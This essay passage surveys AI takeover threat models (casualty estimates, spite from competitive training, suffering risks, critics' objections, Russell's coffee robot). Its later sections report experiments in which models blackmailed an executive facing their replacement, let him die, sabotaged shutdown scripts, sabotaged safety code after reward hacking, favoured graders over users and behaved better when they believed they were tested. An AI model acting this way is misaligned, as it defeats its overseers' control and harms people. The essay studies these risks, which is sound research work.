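| The takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5% | about 25% of people, on average |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people, on average |

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because someone else would pay it to. He then allows a 15 to 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough, because the AI might be impatient, might be racing other AIs, or might never act on such a low priority. Together, these give about a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough. He adds a little for AIs that don't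 want rapid expansion, which leaves about a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

The 5 per cent for the takeover applies only to the 85 per cent of cases in which expansion hasn't already caused extinction, so it adds a little over 4 points to the 15 from expansion. Another 4 points for an active wish to kill bring the total to about 23 per cent, close to his rounded 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 points and brings the average toll to about half of humanity.

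By these numbers, expansion accounts for nearly two-thirds of the extinction risk, which seems to contradict Christiano. Part of the difference is in how they categorize the risks. Greenblatt's figure for expansion includes AIs that are racing each other or in a hurry, which Christiano counts separately from indifference.

The estimate depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. One commenter on the notes put the chance of an AI caring even a little, counting payment from others, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using that range in the same calculation raises the chance of mass death from expansion to nearly 90 per cent. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements here should change what anyone does, since people who survived a takeover would still have lost control of the future.

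### If people fight back

John Clark Levin replied in 2026 that either few people would die or everyone would. For an AI's industry to kill billions and leave the rest alive, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to mind killing billions afterwards. People who learned that the oceans were about to boil would also resist desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Roughly half of the fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill about half of the people on board.

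Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that between 1 and 99 per cent of people die, and a 63 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent die. These figures include futures with no takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. That figure follows if the 63 per cent is made up entirely of futures without a takeover and the middle cases kill half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is about 0.89. On that reading, Levin gives no weight to a takeover that kills almost nobody, though Greenblatt thinks one could happen.

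Greenblatt and Levin disagree less than it first appears, because Greenblatt's average toll of one half isn't a prediction that half of humanity would die. Resistance would also matter most while people still had armies and power stations. Greenblatt's estimate assumes that the AIs have already seized effectively all power, and by then people might be unable to resist enough to be worth killing. Levin's argument is stronger if the takeover is slow enough for people to see it coming.

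### Where spite could come from

Most of the killing described so far requires no ill will. Christiano thinks that training selects for spite far less than evolution did, because he can't see what an AI would gain from it during training. If AIs learned to make threats, he would expect them to do so from calculation rather than instinct. A critic suggested that AIs might become spiteful anyway if developers trained them against each other to make them more competitive, or tried to give them a sense of justice.

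In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI might cause vast suffering, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This includes a general wish to harm, vengefulness, and hostility to a particular group.

Competitive training could reward spite directly. Suppose developers keep whichever of two agents scores higher. An agent with 10 points, facing a rival with 11, can win by giving up one point to reduce the rival's score by three. If the developers judged each agent on its own score, the same move would only lower its score. Spite can also help an agent by giving it a reputation, because others give way to an agent they expect to fight even when fighting hurts it.

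An AI could also learn spite from people. Macé and colleagues say that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. They add that people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Training might not correct excessive vengefulness. If the threat of a savage punishment deters every agent, no agent ever carries out the punishment, so training never penalizes its severity.

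Spite also makes war more likely. In the even fight described earlier, each side would accept any share of the pot above 40 per cent, which leaves 20 points to bargain over. If both sides value a rival's loss half as much as an equal gain of their own, each holds out for about 47 per cent, which leaves only 7 points. If they value a rival's loss as much as their own gain, there is nothing left to bargain over, because each side's loss from war is offset by its rival's equal loss.

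### Outcomes worse than death

A suffering risk is the risk of an outcome with suffering on a vast scale, possibly worse than extinction. An AI could cause such an outcome without spite, for example by threatening to hurt people to extract something from another AI that cared about them, then carrying out the threat to stay credible. Greenblatt mentions threats of this kind and says they would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. In the Center's *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor lists other traits that raise the risk, including a tendency to escalate and a preference for gambles, which can make fighting more attractive because it makes an agent's final share less certain.

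Because humans are prominent in what AI systems learn from, training could also lead a misaligned AI to care about people in particular, but in a way that was bad for them. Greenblatt thinks that on reflection such an AI would probably settle on goals less tied to the people now alive. Near misses in alignment, such as the slightly wrong kinds of caring that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, carry a similar danger. An indifferent AI has no reason to keep anyone alive in misery, so bringing an AI closer to human values could make extinction less likely but some of the worst outcomes more likely.

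Malevolent people might deliberately shape an AI. *What is malevolence?* discusses traits such as sadism, psychopathy and vengefulness, most of which tend to occur together, and notes that people who have them can be hard to recognise. An AI that faithfully served such a person would not be misaligned, because its goals would be the ones its developers intended. Greenblatt's estimate excludes this case because it covers takeovers by misaligned AI.

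Few of these writers think such outcomes likely. Greenblatt gives little weight in his estimate to AI actively wanting to kill people, and Christiano doubts that misaligned AI accounts for most suffering risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) says that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely. It still says that if AI is misaligned, indifference would be better than malice, because powerful AI with malicious traits could produce something significantly worse than the destruction of everything of value. For someone who thinks such an outcome is a hundred times as bad as extinction, a 0.1 per cent chance of it matters as much as a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

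One of Christiano's critics worried that people who heard "50 per cent chance of death" would imagine a small utopia in the other 50 per cent of cases. The critic thought that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of enjoyment in its enemies' suffering, and that being killed might then be preferable from a selfish point of view. Christiano answered that he had not been describing AIs with strong preferences of that sort, and was only disputing that an AI would be completely indifferent.

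Macé and colleagues think it is worth trying to prevent spite even in AI that turns out misaligned, because agents generally protect their preferences, so early influence on them might last. Some measures would take little effort, such as removing vengeful examples from training data. But they aren't confident that developers can shape the goals of an AI they have failed to align, and a less spiteful AI might be easier for others to exploit.

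## Critics who see no motive to kill, and what present AI systems do

Many scientists reject the idea that a superintelligence would kill humanity, whether from malice, indifference or strategy, because they see no reason for a machine to want power. They think people who fear a takeover are attributing a primate drive to machines.

### A drive that evolution gave to people

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He reasons that human intelligence came from natural selection, a competitive process, so in humans it is combined with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. A machine that people design need not have those goals.

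The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for mates. Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

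Much of the critics' argument agrees with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They infer that an AI will have only the goals people give it. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on anyone giving an AI a desire for power, and the example of elephants isn't evidence against it.

The evolutionary argument also depends on people continuing to control which systems get copied. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that natural selection works on software as well as animals and reliably produces selfish creatures. As long as people do the selecting, they can favour docility, as breeders did with livestock, but an AI that reproduced without supervision could become selfish. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, whose work the article discusses, think that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence.

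### The coffee robot

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with a toy example, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is ε. The robot's expected value is 1 − ε if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button no matter how small ε is. Russell stressed that this killing, which is strategic in the terms used here, requires no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

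Zador objected that people might retaliate, or build other robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button brings a risk *r* of losing the coffee, the robot presses only when *r* is smaller than ε. Zador also argued that an all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives to killing, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is also something to avoid. That is a fair reply about takeover, but Zador's point still applies to killing, because under the coffee argument a robot has a reason to disable people who might interfere but no reason to kill people who can't.

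LeCun's main answer was that designers would add a safeguard. If the robot receives a penalty *k* for harming someone, it presses only when ε, the chance of shutdown, is larger than *k*. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, a penalty equal to 2 per cent of the coffee's value would be enough to stop it. He compared omitting the safeguard to building a car without brakes. If the safeguard failed, he said, people could add new terms to the objective or build a specialised machine to stop the rogue one.

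It is hard to list every harm that needs a penalty. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, Russell argued that capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw this as evidence that people notice such mistakes and correct them. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the debate, thought the disagreement depended on whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but Russell might not.

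According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun still expects future AI to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, which would make it safe by construction. By contrast, developers of current language models shape a model's behaviour through training, without writing down an objective that penalises harming people, and they can't determine the model's goals by inspecting the result.

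Pinker calls the accidental version of the catastrophe self-refuting. He says it assumes that people would be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that the AI would be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. The objection about the AI's stupidity doesn't address the indifference argument, in which the AI may understand what people meant and not care. MIRI notes that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without sharing their values. Pinker's objection about testing depends on how much testing can reveal.

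### Whether an AI has to want anything

Some reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doubt that AI has goals. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the book confuses predicting the world with steering it. It says that Google Maps predicts a journey time but can't drive the car, and that language models likewise only predict the next item in a sequence, while any planning comes from conventional software that engineers put around the model. This description is out of date, because developers now train the models themselves to complete long tasks, and the models write and run software with little help.

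Changing Lanes' *Book Review* makes a better objection to the book's example of a self-driving taxi that learns to find its way through any city. The book infers that such flexibility involves something like wanting to arrive. The reviewer replies that the taxi finds a way round a closed road for the same reason a chess program defends its queen, because its design produces that output from that input. On this view, such a system wants nothing and so would not mind being shut down.

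MIRI uses the chess engine Stockfish to argue that a system can persistently steer towards an outcome without human-like desires. Stockfish defends its queen, and nothing an opponent does will persuade it to go easy. The indifference argument depends on whether the taxi would pursue one outcome across very different situations, including ones in which people try to stop it, not on whether it "really" wants to reach the airport. Changing Lanes is right that the taxi example doesn't show this persistence.

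### What Marcus's review answers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement*. He announced the review in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, where he advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the review at length in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus agrees that AI might go rogue, that nobody can yet make machines behave in human-compatible ways, and that governments should worry more. He rejects two of the book's premises as he states them: that any AI smarter than people will inevitably seek to eliminate them, and that people could do nothing to stop it. He also complains that the book's scenario strings together many unlikely events.

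Mowshowitz reports that Marcus supports the first of these objections by pointing out that existing AIs have shown no malice, though the word "malice" appears in Mowshowitz's summary and not in the passages he quotes from Marcus. The observation would count against a prediction that AIs will be hateful, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not make. An indifferent AI without the means to take anyone's resources would also show no malice. Mowshowitz adds that earlier systems were too weak to use drastic solutions.

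Marcus's phrase "seek to eliminate" has a similar problem because it describes deliberate killing. He also doubts that an AI would succeed in taking over, but this leaves open what would happen if it did.

### The case that ordinary training will work

Alignment by default is the view that ordinary training methods will probably produce AI that does not turn against humans. A philosophy blogger defended this view in a long review of the book, and Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a detailed reply.

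Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, yet humans use contraception. The blogger thinks the comparison fails in several ways. Developers can plan ahead, which evolution could not, and they deliberately train for good behaviour in situations unlike those they began with. They can also try to reward the motive itself, whereas evolution rewarded creatures that reproduced whether or not they cared about reproducing. And they can punish any move towards killing or disempowering people much more heavily than other faults. Even in familiar conditions, training has produced better results than evolution did. The blogger also argues that a model that was going to turn against people should by now have considered a takeover in its written reasoning, and says this has never happened.

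Developers do have foresight, and that is a real difference. But they can only reward what they observe, so they can't reward a motive directly.

The blogger estimates a 90 per cent chance that people will eventually build superintelligent agents, and a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training will then prevent catastrophe. If it doesn't, there is a 70 per cent chance that better methods will. If those fail too, there is a 60 per cent chance that people will see an alarming near miss and shut the AI down, and finally a 20 per cent chance that the AI would be unable to defeat humanity. The chance that everything goes wrong is

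$$0.9\times0.3\times0.3\times0.4\times0.8\approx0.026$$

or 2.6 per cent, which the blogger considers alarmingly high. The figure covers any takeover, including one that people survive. If Greenblatt is right that a takeover would bring extinction about a quarter of the time, the chance of extinction by this route would be about 0.65 per cent.

Harms objects that multiplying stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 per cent feels modest, would get a 63 per cent chance of doom by the same method. The probability given to each stage also has to take full account of the earlier failures. If ordinary training failed because nobody could tell what goals a model had, the better methods would face the same problem. Lowering both 70 per cent figures to 30 per cent raises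 the total from 2.6 to 14 per cent.

The two also disagree about what today's friendly chatbots show. Harms says that training on human approval produces whatever people approve of, so slaveholders would have got an AI that argued for slavery. He thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. He cites hostile outbursts by Microsoft's Sydney chatbot and flattery by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The blogger conceded to Harms that earlier models were not so much nice as lacking in agency.

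Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the underlying problem with a hypothetical AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, but it might equally come to like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from its owner. All of these motives produce a red barn in training. They lead to different behaviour only when the AI has other options, such as painting everything else red or getting the approving looks some other way.

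The example shows that good behaviour in training doesn't identify the motive, but it doesn't show that the motive is likely to be dangerous. Genuine concern for the owner would also lead someone to paint the barn. In its essay on unfalsifiable doom, Mechanize Work complains that the book offers vague theory and parables where readers would expect evidence. Since 2025, researchers have been running experiments that bear on which motives training produces.

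### Blackmail and shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into invented companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with control of the company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent. In a more contrived version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the emergency call that would have saved him.

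The models often wrote out their reasons, which were mostly calculations about leverage and time. Harmful behaviour largely disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's. These results fit strategic harm much better than spite. A model that cared enough about the executive would not have let him die.

The models may instead have been completing a story, since the affair and the deadline made blackmail an obvious next step and the scenario ruled out most gentler options. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test, which is some evidence against this reading. The difference also suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested, so tests may understate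 how often they would misbehave.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a test closer to Russell's coffee robot. A model worked through a series of maths problems and received a warning that the computer would shut down before it finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined this set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning showed confusion about whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown took priority. When they stated plainly that the shutdown did, the resistance disappeared in both Gemini and o3. The blogger cites this finding to explain away the blackmail too, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied only the shutdown test.

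In later work from Palisade, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter and colleagues (2025) found that some models still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to, in one set-up up to 97 per cent of the time. Small changes in wording changed the rate a great deal, and a settled drive to survive should be less sensitive to wording. But a model that merely overvalues finishing its task would still fit Russell's description of a robot with no survival instinct.

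### The nearest thing to malice

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice to users and proposals that AI should enslave humans.

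The change seems to have depended on what the training examples implied about the assistant's character. The harm in the code was not enough to cause it. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the trained model stayed almost entirely normal.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this. The researchers identified a pattern of activity inside the model, associated with morally dubious characters in its training text, that strengthened as the model became misaligned. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic saw a similar change in a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model also tried to sabotage safety research code in 12 per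 cent of trials. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour.

These results fit malice better than any others so far, and they support the worry that AI could learn spite from people. The model may only be playing a villain, but if it had access to a power station, it could do the same damage whether or not its hostility was sincere. The hostility was easy to remove, which is encouraging for alignment by default, but it was also worryingly easy to cause, since the researchers had set out only to teach the model to write bad code.

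### Pleasing the grader, and sparing the author

Researchers have now observed one of the motives in the barn example, a liking for approving looks, in an experiment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues of Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward.

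An AI that mainly wanted high marks would bear people no ill will, but it would also have little reason to spare them once it controlled the marks. This result therefore supports indifference more than the other results do. Safety training might change this behavior, and siding with a grader on a task is much less extreme than seizing control of the grading.

Another experiment points towards concern for others. In a later preface to its review, Changing Lanes reports that Anthropic had models grade transcripts and warned them that a negative judgment would get the transcript's author punished. The models judged about 74 per cent of the transcripts favourably, but only 3 per cent of the same transcripts when a positive judgment would bring the punishment. The reviewer, who had doubted that AI wants anything, took this as a step towards AI having goals.

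A grader that didn't care what happened to the author would have given similar marks both times. The obvious explanation is that the models were being merciful, and Christiano and Greenblatt hope an AI would care at least slightly in this way. The models may also have been imitating the leniency of people in their training text, or taking the mention of punishment as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

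### How far the results reach

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claim in October and on balance agreed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Harms says something similar about friendly chatbots. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent and said the danger did not come from present models, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

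MIRI compares such tests to giving a candidate for high office some power in a board game while the candidate knows you are watching. Better tests could hide the watcher, but the models would still be weak. The models that blackmailed an executive or sided with a grader were dealing with people who had power over them, so their behaviour is better evidence of how a takeover might start than of how people would be treated afterwards. An AI that had already taken over would have to decide whether to give up a tiny share of its resources for people who could neither help nor stop it. The grading experiment comes closest to that choice because the punishment fell on someone else, but those models didn't have to give up anything to show mercy.
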